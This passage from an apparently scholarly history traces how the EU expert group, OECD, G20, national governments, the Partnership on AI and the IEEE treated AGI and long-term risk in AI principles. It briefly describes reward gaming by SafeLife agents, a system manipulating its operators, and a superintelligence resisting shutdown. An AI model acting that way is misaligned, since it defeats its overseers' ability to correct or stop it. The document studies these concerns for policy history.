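| Status | "highly controversial", with no agreement in the group | Part of the adopted text |
| Description of the concerns | "critical long-term concerns", speculative "by their very nature" | "hypothetical" long-term concerns |
| Examples | In the main text: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | In footnote 76: the same kinds of system, plus superintelligence |
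| What could go wrong | A footnote on each example; AGI "might lose alignment with human values" | No explanation |
| Doubts | Probability "may from today's perspective be very low" | Many people consider the examples unrealistic |
| Action | "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess these topics regularly |

The draft defined an artificial moral agent as a system that reaches its own moral judgments and acts on them. The drafters worried that such systems would make it hard to hold people responsible for what happens. They also warned that artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering in machines, and noted that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States already had the stated aim of building it.

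The footnote on AGI describes a system that develops a more powerful successor, which could then do the same. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, its successors might not keep them. This differs from the danger of a badly chosen goal in Bostrom's book, because here the designers choose well and the goal changes later. The drafters added that none of this applied to current systems.

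They then reasoned, much as the Asilomar participants had in principle 21, that a risk assessment should not ignore an event that could do great harm, even if its probability might be very low. Since nobody could calculate the probability of an unprecedented event, they wanted to spend money on finding out more.

A short paragraph of the section survived in the April text, so Klöver and Fanta are wrong to report that the section "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote. The paragraph still gives the potentially high impact of such concerns as a reason to keep them under review. But the April text lost most of what made the draft informative. It notes that people disagree about AGI but doesn't explain why anyone considers it dangerous, and it replaces the call for resources with a call for regular assessments, without specifying who should do them or how often.

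The new position of the long-term concerns in the document also mattered because the assessment list follows the group's seven requirements. The group derived these requirements from its ethical principles, and the EU's AI Act later referred to them. One requirement is human agency and oversight, so developers got questions about keeping people in charge of a system. The long-term concerns were not a requirement, so the list had no separate questions about them.

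The group had come closer to linking the two in December, when a footnote in the draft's section on human oversight ranked systems on five levels of autonomy. The drafters wrote that a legal framework and international conventions "seem necessary and desirable" for machines at the top level, which would need to understand social rules and might need full moral judgment.

In December the group published section 5.5 with a warning that it had not agreed on the contents, and asked readers twice for their opinions. The weaker passage that all 52 members adopted in April was therefore not simply a retreat from a commitment. Its list of examples was also longer, because it included superintelligence, which the draft had not mentioned by name.

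### Where the members disagreed

Smuha writes that AGI and artificial moral agents caused the most discussion, and that the members debated them "until the last hour of the last meeting". According to Metzinger's slides, the group had hoped to agree in principle on the first two chapters on February 14, more than a month earlier.

The public consultation could not settle the matter because the comments were as divided as the group. Smuha calls AGI the most blatant example of conflicting comments. Some researchers thought it essential to draw attention to the ethical consequences of AGI, while others doubted that anyone could build it.

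According to Smuha, the members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. The final wording closely matches this division, with the agreed part in the paragraph and the disputed part in the footnote. Neither the footnote, which refers to "many others", nor Smuha gives numbers for either side.

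She also reports that on the most controversial points, including AGI, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. As the coordinator, she had a reason to play down the power of industry, but Klöver and Fanta, who thought industry had far too much power, support her on this point. They report that two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Their article is based on interviews with Metzinger and other members and includes no comment from Floridi or Dignum, so the threat is less certain than the more general claim that there were academics on both sides.

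Floridi and Dignum both co-wrote the AI4People paper, which condensed the Asilomar principles. If the report is right, they also opposed the passage that brought AGI back. They may simply have thought all along that other problems deserved the space.

The supporters had outside help from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk. In his post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he writes that he and Metzinger worked together on some text toward the end of the drafting, and that none of it got into the final version. He does not specify there what the text was about.

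### The removed red lines and the charge of ethics washing

The day after the Commission published the guidelines, Metzinger made his complaints public in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the text a compromise of which he was not proud. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also calls it "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says it ignores long-term risks. The last point is an exaggeration, since a paragraph on those risks survived in the final text.

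His more serious charge was about "red lines", things nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for proposing them. They held several workshops and drew up a list. Klöver and Fanta's examples are research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In his op-ed, Metzinger also mentions the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control. A ban on such AI could have applied to a superintelligence and to an opaque credit-scoring program already in use.

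Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term, according to members the two journalists interviewed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC blamed the head of Digitaleurope, a technology industry lobby group, who declined to comment. By the last day of the final meeting, Metzinger's slides contained the line "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

The change had begun before the consultation. All four of Klöver and Fanta's examples correspond to topics that the December draft already listed under "critical concerns", where the drafters wrote that they disagreed about how much concern each one deserved.

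As part of his charge of ethics washing, Metzinger claimed that ethical debates delay regulation, and there was some evidence for this. The group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta argue that this gave companies more time without binding rules. But the delay was short, as the group published its policy recommendations on June 26, 2019, after promising them for May in its draft.

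Smuha replies that criticism of the group for producing a voluntary text is misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. She adds that when commenters on the draft suspected ethics washing, the group set up a small legal task force to separate the legal duties in the text from the ethical ones. The group also restated that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation. In June, it recommended exploring binding rules for the same "critical concerns" that had replaced the red lines.

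The final text kept some absolute limits. Smuha quotes it as treating some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing. It also says that developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger's claim that the document contained no non-negotiable principles was therefore too strong. His criticism was stronger on practical use, because a developer can follow a ban on citizen scoring without first deciding what dignity requires.

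Other members and commentators were also divided. Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, praised the guidelines as a clear benchmark for responsible AI development. Molavi (2019), responding to Smuha's article, questioned how diverse the group was and argued for effective red lines and law enforcement. In 2020 Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, two ethicists from the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts in writing its white paper on AI.

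Metzinger never rejected the project as a whole. He considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that Europe's basic idea was exactly right. In the slides, he also proposed that 12.5% of "the investment" go to a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities, which would have moved the debate and a lot of money to people like him.

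His criticism combines the loss of the red lines with the shrinking of the passage on AGI, but the two had different causes. Companies and their lobbyists appear to have been the main opponents of the red lines, though a Zalando employee had helped to write them. The loss of the red lines is therefore fairly good evidence that industry weakened the guidelines. The only named opponents on AGI were academics, and the available accounts suggest that the passage shrank because of disbelief rather than commercial interest.

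### A weaker passage that everyone signed

Of the three accounts, continuity fits the passage best, though only in a weak form. The drafters softened the wording and kept the subject, as that account predicts, and advocates of the concern took part and signed the result. But the advocates lost the explanation of the danger and the request for research money, and had to accept a footnote describing the doubters as the majority. Later readers who took up only the seven requirements would encounter very little of the concern.

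The reduction gives some support to the displacement account, as do the AI4People headings, under which the long-term principles had already lost most of their content. The reason for the reduction fits the account less well. The members cut the passage after months of argument because some of them thought the danger was unrealistic, which suggests the topic still had their attention. The guidelines also run to about 40 pages, so a few more lines on AGI would not have crowded out fairness or privacy.

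Routinization explains the guidelines' treatment of human oversight better than their treatment of AGI. Oversight became a requirement accompanied by questions. The phrase "regular assessments" also suggests a procedure for AGI, but the group assigned nobody to carry them out. The result resembles the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

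## The OECD recommendation and national strategies

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two governments adopted it two months after the last meeting of the EU's experts, who had argued about AGI until the final hour. Its principles mention neither AGI nor any catastrophe, and the G20 copied them within three weeks. Some governments said more about advanced AI in their own documents.

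### How the OECD drafted its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to set up an expert group to "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The governments on the committee wanted people and companies to use AI, and they saw distrust as an obstacle.

The OECD lists 55 members of its AI expert group. Countries and the European Commission sent 33, and the OECD invited 13 as individual experts. The other nine represented business, trade unions, civil society and technical associations. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that had ordered the work. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind were among the invited experts, but the list includes nobody from FLI, FHI, CSER or MIRI.

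The experts met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai on February 8 and 9. Juárez Mojica (2019), a Mexican telecommunications commissioner and member of the group, reported that the experts reviewed the whole text in Dubai and approved it in general terms.

The committee then turned the experts' text into a draft recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result in mid-March. On May 22, 2019, the 36 member countries adopted it, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, acknowledged that AI was "fuelling anxieties and ethical concerns", according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He wanted governments to make sure that people could trust AI with their safety and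 privacy, but he did not mention the fear of losing control of it.

### What the governments committed themselves to

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, unlike an OECD decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. It is a political commitment, with the expectation that governments "will do their best to implement" it, but a government that does nothing faces no penalty. As the main check, the committee had to monitor what governments did and report to the OECD's Council within five years.

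Non-binding recommendations can still influence law. When it announced the AI recommendation, the OECD pointed out that its privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The OECD had an interest in comparing the two, but the precedent explains why governments negotiated over a text that no court would enforce.

The recommendation has two sections. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI. The second contains five recommendations to governments: invest in research, develop data and computing infrastructure, adapt regulation, train workers, and cooperate internationally.

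The G20's digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on June 8 and 9, 2019, and attached both sections to their statement as the G20 AI Principles. In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the first section but only "takes note of" the second. The principles now also had the support of China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, G20 members that had not adopted the OECD text in May. At the end of June, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed the principles and described them as non-binding. A year later the G20's digital ministers supported both sections, according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, but each country promised to act only "in accordance with national priorities".

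The G20 ministers in Tsukuba also listed the challenges they associated with AI: changes in the labor market, privacy, security, "ethical issues", new digital divides and the need for training. The list omits advanced AI, but this is limited evidence that the world's largest economies broadly agreed it was not a concern. The G20 copied its principles from the OECD, so the two texts count as roughly one judgment about what to include.

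### The five principles and the wording on safety

The 2019 principles are:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** Those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
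- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** The wording is in the table below.
- **Accountability.** Those who develop, deploy or operate a system should answer for its proper functioning.

The fourth principle is the only one that deals with safety directly.

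| Part of the principle | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard | "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" |
| Circumstances | "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" |
| Test | "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk" |
| First method | "traceability, including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions" |
| Second method | "a systematic risk management approach to each phase" of the lifecycle |
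| Risks named | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" |

The test is broad enough to cover a catastrophe. If a system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, few people would call that risk reasonable. The principle also applies before a system is in use, because the OECD defines the lifecycle as beginning with design.

Traceability and risk management are better suited to smaller harms. Traceability means keeping records so that people can later work out why a system produced a certain result. If a bank's software rejects the wrong customers, the bank can use these records to find and correct the fault. They would help much less after a disaster that left nobody able to correct anything. Risk management works best for failures that have happened often enough for people to estimate their likelihood.

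The recommendation uses the word "long-term" twice, once about public investment and once about expertise. The governments conceded in the preamble that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". They responded with a general call for trustworthy systems and public debate, whereas the EU's experts had proposed in their December draft spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

In a November 2018 speech, Marc Rotenberg, a member of the expert group, urged OECD countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, according to EPIC (2018), the privacy organization he led. The last of the 12 guidelines requires an institution to terminate an AI system if people can no longer control it. The 2019 recommendation contains no such duty, only a remark that the decision to retire a system may come at any point during its operation. Governments added a provision on overriding and decommissioning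 unsafe systems in 2024. EPIC's account of the speech focuses on human rights and public participation, so it is not evidence that the delegates debated the termination clause.

The trade unions had more success. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by the unions' advisory committee to the OECD after the first expert meeting, complained that many proposals on the effects of AI were limited to training. The unions wanted collective bargaining and help for displaced workers on the agenda. The final text refers to "internationally recognised labour rights", "social dialogue" and a "fair transition" for workers. The unions had two members in the group, but their task was also easier because jobs were already on the OECD staff's list of policy issues.

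### Whether the experts discussed AGI

By the time the experts started work, the OECD's staff had chosen a short time horizon for their related research. On October 10, 2018, about two weeks after the first meeting, Perset and Nishigata (2018), in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, told a network of members of parliament that the organization's analytical report would cover AI "in the present and near-term". They listed the main policy issues as access to technology and data, skills, innovation, open markets, jobs, fairness and trust. Under trust they included safety, security and liability. The finished report, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, kept the same time horizon. Its policy chapter, *Public policy considerations* (OECD, 2019), covers fairness, privacy, bias, robustness, safety and accountability.

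Formally, this limit applied to the report, not the principles, but the same organization was preparing both, and its staff presented them as parts of one program.

The group's scoping paper, published after the adoption, also suggests a practical agenda. In its summary of the paper, the OECD highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. Juárez Mojica helped lead the subgroup on the definition, which had to be technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to still apply as the technology changed. Neither that summary nor the accounts by Juárez Mojica and the unions mentions discussion of AGI or long-term risk.

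The 2019 definition describes a system that works toward "human-defined objectives". This wording allows for Bostrom's scenario of a badly chosen goal but omits goals that a system might develop along the way. Governments removed "human-defined" in 2023, and the OECD's *What is AI?* explains that some systems can develop sub-objectives of their own.

At least some of the experts must have known about the concern. Clark worked at OpenAI and another member, Konstantinos Karachalios, worked at the IEEE, and both organizations had written about AGI. The day after the experts finished in Dubai, a separate conference on AI governance took place at the same hotel. Its organizers had offered 14 discussion topics, including "Governance of the Development of AGI". Juárez Mojica stayed for the conference and attended sessions on standards, government services, education and infrastructure for drones.

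The most likely explanation is that AGI fell outside the job the governments had given the group, and that nobody fought hard to include it. Someone may also have raised the subject and met with indifference, which an official summary would probably leave out. The displacement account predicts a contest for space, but the OECD's records show no sign of one, or of the kind of argument that divided the EU's experts.

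The OECD later discussed AGI separately from the principles. In October 2021, its network of government foresight specialists heard Glenn's talk *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2021). By 2023, the OECD had an expert group on AI futures that explicitly considered AGI.

### What the national strategies were about

Governments wrote most of their AI strategies to promote an industry. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, China's State Council aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Austria's ambition was similar but smaller. According to a description published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Austria's planned strategy was meant to make Austrian AI companies more competitive while "taking into account risks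 possibly arising for society".

Comparative studies find this emphasis across many countries. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2018) sorted the contents of national and regional strategies into eight policy areas: research, talent, skills and the future of work, industrial policy, ethics, data and infrastructure, AI in government, and social inclusion. Risks from advanced AI did not have their own area. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) found that the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and massively disruptive development and appealed to international competition.

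Trust was the main ethical theme that suited this purpose. In the preamble to the OECD recommendation, governments said they hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". A company that could prove its product was fair and secure would sell more of it. Nobody was selling a product whose customers worried about superintelligence, so this commercial argument gave governments no reason to address the subject.

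The OECD's own follow-up had a similar emphasis. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, the organisation's June 2021 report on national policies examined how countries were carrying out the five recommendations to governments, which cover investment, infrastructure, regulation, skills and cooperation, and do not include the safety principle.

The absence of AGI from most national strategies is weak evidence about what governments believed, because governments don't usually set out their fears in an industrial strategy. A finance ministry can leave extinction out of a plan for start-ups, just as it would leave out nuclear war, while other officials study the risk.

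### What governments wrote about advanced AI

The White House report of October 2016 gave superintelligence little weight in current policy but recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published the same month, was more specific about that research. The plan stated that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement". It called for systems that check whether they still serve their designers' original goals, and for ways to confine a system while people evaluate it. The Trump administration kept this passage when it updated the plan in 2019.

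The White House took up the second half of its advice in the research plan, but the passage was a small part of a long document, and the plan set priorities without providing money.

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented a draft resolution on legal rules for robots. According to the draft, AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability to "ensure the survival of the species". The resolution that Parliament adopted on February 16, 2017 dropped this warning and replaced the estimate of a few decades with the statement that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

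This happened before most of the principles documents existed, so they can't have caused it. The rest of the resolution is about more ordinary problems, such as who should pay when a robot injures someone. It also asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons". That proposal drew far more criticism than the sentence about surpassing human intelligence.

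The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee defined general AI but devoted almost all of the report to narrow systems, which perform specific tasks. It thought that films and the press gave the public a misleading picture of AI. Yet the last of its five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This could apply to a weapon, a fraudulent chatbot or a superintelligence, but the report's focus on narrow systems suggests that the committee mostly had the first two in mind.

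China's documents took the opposite approach to the European Parliament's. The 2017 plan listed mathematical models for general AI among its research goals, without presenting general AI as a danger. It called for development to be "safe, reliable and controllable". It also advised officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, so losing control of a highly capable system was not its main long-term concern.

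Two years later, in June 2019, an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight governance principles. In the last one, on agile governance, the committee called for continuing research on the potential risks of future, more advanced AI. The clause is as mild as the one in the previous month's Beijing principles, and the two are probably linked, because Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing text, also belonged to this committee. A national body had now taken up a concern that the State Council's plan had left out, which is one of the better pieces of evidence for the continuity account, though Zeng's involvement may explain both clauses.

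The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers chaired by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed a slightly different definition in October 2019, which referred to "unintended escalatory or other behavior" and allowed for automatic as well as human deactivation. The word "escalatory" indicates that the board had in mind a weapon or defense system that starts or widens a conflict by mistake.

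An off switch is also the obvious safeguard against a superintelligence, but Bostrom had argued that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to stop people from using it. The Pentagon's principle does not address that possibility. It is a good example of concern about a known military danger becoming routine procedure, but weak evidence of concern about advanced AI.

The British government was the most explicit about long-term risk. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, it wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Under the strategy, the Office for AI was to coordinate the assessment of long-term safety across government, and officials were to work with defense experts and leading researchers on how to anticipate catastrophic risks. Most of the strategy, however, was about investment, skills and the spread of AI through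 the economy.

### Considered and set aside, or never considered

Leaving AGI out of a document means something different if the drafters discussed it than if they never thought of it. The table sorts the texts by the signs, in the text or its drafting records, that the drafters considered AGI.

| Document | Treatment of advanced AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, Oct 2016 | Discussed at length, with little impact on policy | Considered and set aside, except for research |
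| European Parliament resolution, Feb 2017 | Possibility kept, danger removed | Considered and mostly set aside |
| China's development plan, July 2017 | General AI as a research goal | No sign that drafters considered the danger |
| House of Lords report, April 2018 | Defined, then largely left alone | Considered and set aside |
| OECD recommendation, May 2019 | None | No sign of consideration by the group |
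| G20 principles, June 2019 | None | Copied from the OECD |
| China's governance principles, June 2019 | Research on future risks | Considered and kept |
| Pentagon principles, Feb 2020 | None, though systems need an off switch | No sign of consideration |
| UK strategy, Sept 2021 | AGI named as a long-term risk | Considered and kept |

"No sign" means only that there is no known record of discussion, since officials can discuss a subject without leaving one. The OECD recommendation is the hardest to classify because several of its experts knew about the debate and could have raised the idea, even if nobody did.

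The documents in which officials considered the danger and set it aside all date from before mid-2018. The two texts in this small group that kept the concern and attached a task to it are from 2019 and 2021. The displacement account would be easier to defend if officials had set AGI aside more firmly as principles documents multiplied. Neither the White House committee nor the Lords argued that fairness or privacy deserved the space more, though the White House committee did see work on present problems as preparation for later ones.

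## Existential-risk organizations in the drafting bodies

FLI, FHI, CSER and MIRI all had people in bodies that drafted or promoted principles, though none had a member in the OECD's expert group. The Partnership on AI's members included FHI, FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Staff from MIRI, FLI and FHI made up half of an IEEE committee on superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI, sat on the EU's expert group.

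| Body | From existential-risk organizations | Since | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | FHI, FLI, Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2017 | 3 of 53 partners |
| IEEE committee on AGI and superintelligence | Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Richard Mallah (FLI), Carrick Flynn (FHI) | 2016 | 3 of 6 members |
| EU expert group | Jaan Tallinn (CSER, FLI) | 2018 | 1 of 52 members |
| OECD expert group | None | 2018 | 0 of 55 members |

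### The Partnership on AI and its safety group

Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on September 28, 2016, and Apple joined early the next year. Researchers from the companies led it at first. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, noted that one of these researchers, Francesca Rossi of IBM, was also on FLI's scientific advisory board. Bostrom, another member of that board, said in a comment for the launch that he was encouraged to see the industry taking the initiative.

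The companies' founding tenets are mostly about openness, dialogue and shared benefits, but one commits the partners to making AI robust and trustworthy and keeping it within secure limits. Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists topics for best practice ranging from fairness to "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness". "Containment" is an unusual word in AI ethics principles. Researchers who worry about superintelligence use it to mean keeping a dangerous system inside a closed environment, but it also has an ordinary engineering sense, and the Partnership did not say which it meant.

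FHI joined the Partnership on AI in May 2017, along with 21 other organizations that included Sony, UNICEF and Human Rights Watch. It planned to work on "safety-critical AI", one of the Partnership's main themes, which was broad enough to cover both the Partnership's interests and FHI's. The Partnership described the theme in terms of medicine, transportation and the prevention of "thousands of needless deaths". FHI had worked with DeepMind on the more distant problem of how to keep learning systems from avoiding human interruption, according to Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017).

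FLI and the Berkeley center followed on October 17, 2017, when the Partnership on AI announced them as partners alongside Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute. The Partnership then had 53 partners. Neither MIRI nor CSER was among them, though Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which shared several researchers with CSER, had joined in May.

Representatives met in Berlin later that month. Heer (2018), a member of the fairness group, reports that this meeting and later surveys of the members led to three working groups, on safety-critical AI; fairness, transparency and accountability; and labor and the economy. Safety was therefore among the members' first choices, which doesn't fit the idea that fairness had pushed it aside.

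According to Partnership on AI's *Working Groups* (2018), the safety group first met on May 24, 2018, after the other two groups. Its chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. In its charter, which the Partnership posted as *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), the group called safety both an "urgent short-term question" and "a pressing longer-term question". It expected more capable systems to need new "social and technical foundations". The topics it listed were closer to existing products: attacks on deployed systems, ways to measure safety, computer security and human factors. The charter does not mention AGI or any catastrophe.

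### SafeLife, a test for side effects

Eckersley became the Partnership's director of research in September 2018. The best-documented product of its safety work is a test he helped write, which *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) released to other researchers. The test is for reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect points. Such a system may damage things its designers forgot to mention while it collects them. The Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its owner doesn't want it to step on the cat or rob the grocer to save money, but nobody could list everything it should not do.

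SafeLife is a puzzle based on the Game of Life, in which every cell on a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. SafeLife adds a player who can walk around the grid and create or destroy cells. The player earns points for building certain patterns or removing red ones, and a safe player leaves the green ones alone.

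The researchers trained players on five tasks and graded them on 100 fixed levels for each. Those trained only to earn points did well and made a mess. One learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything nearby. The researchers then subtracted points whenever a cell changed from its starting state, with mixed results:

- On boards that stayed still unless the player acted, a player with this penalty removed most of the red cells without harming the green ones, though it was much slower. Another, which had to build patterns, became so cautious that it wandered around and never finished.
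- On boards that changed by themselves, the penalty also counted changes the player had not caused. The player responded by destroying the cells that produced new patterns, so a rule against side effects caused a new one.
- In mazes, even a very small penalty stopped players from finding the exit and did not make them noticeably safer.

The second result is a toy version of Bostrom's argument, because the player did what its score rewarded and its designers had chosen the wrong score. The same experiment is useful to makers of household robots. The Partnership wrote in *SafeLife* that side effects have "both short- and long-term implications". This is fairly good evidence for the continuity account, since the research problem stayed the same while the language became milder. But SafeLife was a tool for researchers, and no member company had to use it on a product.

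### The IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

The IEEE gave existential-risk organizations much more control over a text. It divided the more than 100 contributors to the first draft of its guidelines (December 2016) among committees, one of which wrote only about AGI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah, who directed AI projects at FLI, chaired that committee. The other members were Carrick Flynn of FHI, Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and two professors of computer science, Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy. MIRI (2016) reported in its newsletter that Bourgon had also moderated a workshop on the subject at the project's first meeting.

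These organizations had members on other committees too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of CSER helped write the general principles. Tallinn served on the committee for building values into machines, and Mallah also chaired the one on autonomous weapons.

The chapter on AGI takes up seven pages of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). The committee wanted every AI research team to pursue five goals:

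1. Contribute to research on known safety problems.
2. Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to the people who operate them.
3. Build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden gain in their own abilities.
5. Keep systems "corrigible", meaning that they do not resist when their operators shut them down or change them.

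The committee also wanted systems to be "safe by design". A system that would manipulate its operators if it could does not qualify. Restrictions and alarms should be only a backup. The committee used the programming language C to show why teams should start early on safety. Its designers chose a compact way of storing text that left programs open to a common kind of attack, and the weakness was still causing damage decades later.

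The committee's remaining recommendations were about institutions. Organizations should set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Researchers who thought their laboratory was neglecting safety should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of punishment. Teams should share safety research openly but weigh the risks before publishing other results. The committee ended with Bostrom's rule that superintelligence should serve all humanity, which the Asilomar participants adopted in almost the same words a few weeks later.

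The committee compared the possible effects of future AI to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and warned that nobody could guarantee a good outcome, but it did not mention human extinction anywhere in the chapter. People from MIRI, FLI and FHI chose this language for their own chapter, so mild wording in a principles document is not a reliable sign that someone had overruled the people who were worried.

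The demand for review boards also complicates the routinization account, because here the people worried about superintelligence themselves asked for the boards and saw them as a way to act on their concern.

### How the chapter disappeared

The chapter remained in the second draft of December 2017. An outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017) shows one change to the chapter's first heading. In 2016 the committee measured a system's capability partly by its ability to "optimize more complex objective functions". In 2017 it wrote of the ability to perform with greater autonomy in more domains. The new heading is easier to read but omits optimization, which is central to the argument about badly chosen goals.

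The IEEE published the comments it received on this draft in *EADv2 Feedback*. In one of the first, Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, wrote that fear mongering doesn't work and that "the imagery of men and robots taking over" had to stop. She objected to pictures and did not ask the IEEE to remove the chapter.

The first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, has no chapter on AGI. In the acknowledgments, the editors wrote that "for timing reasons" they could not include the work of the committees on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). They thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and wrote that the chapters could still appear, in the same work or elsewhere, once they had completed their review and the IEEE had accepted them.

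This explanation is plausible. The chapter on extended reality, hardly a forbidden topic, also missed the deadline. But the deadline doesn't explain why a chapter that had appeared in two drafts wasn't ready for the third version. Weapons and AGI were also two of the most disputed subjects in the field, and disagreement can slow a review. There is no direct evidence that anyone at the IEEE blocked the chapter. Mallah stayed on the project's executive committee, which is slight evidence against the idea that the organization wanted to drop the subject.

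The finished edition had chapters on well-being, personal data, law and sustainable development, but it no longer had one on superintelligence. The IEEE's first projects to turn its guidelines into technical standards also covered other topics. By the end of 2016 it had approved three, on handling ethical concerns during design, on transparency and on data privacy.

### Tallinn's seat and CSER's submission to the EU

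Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was one of the 52 experts who argued over AGI and then signed the EU's guidelines. His seat gave the existential-risk organizations a vote, but we can't tell from it what he argued for. CSER's written advice to the group is better evidence. Two CSER researchers, Avin and Belfield, submitted it during the public consultation that ended on February 1, 2019.

They praised the draft and singled out robustness and safety as requirements that work best when they stand alone. Nobody would call a bridge trustworthy, they wrote, if it was unreliable or unsafe for its users. Most of their proposals came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had written with 24 other experts, on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI within five years. They recommended, among other things:

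- **Red teaming.** Security experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.
- **Confidential reporting.** People who discover a flaw tell the developer first, so that there is time to fix it.
- **Secure hardware.** Chips for AI could have features that prevent copying, restrict access or make it easier to audit what they are doing.
- **Monitoring of resources.** In some circumstances, it might be feasible to keep track of hardware, talent, code and data, as inspectors already do with nuclear material and chemical plants.
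- **Risk assessment before publication.** Developers would consider the possible misuse of sensitive research before deciding how much of it to release.

Avin and Belfield did not mention AGI, although the draft had invited comments on its section about long-term concerns. They also advised against frightening people. They wrote that both the "robot apocalypse" trope and the opposite story, in which automation makes everyone better off, had "obvious shortcomings". They suggested describing AI as a dual-use technology, one that can do good or harm.

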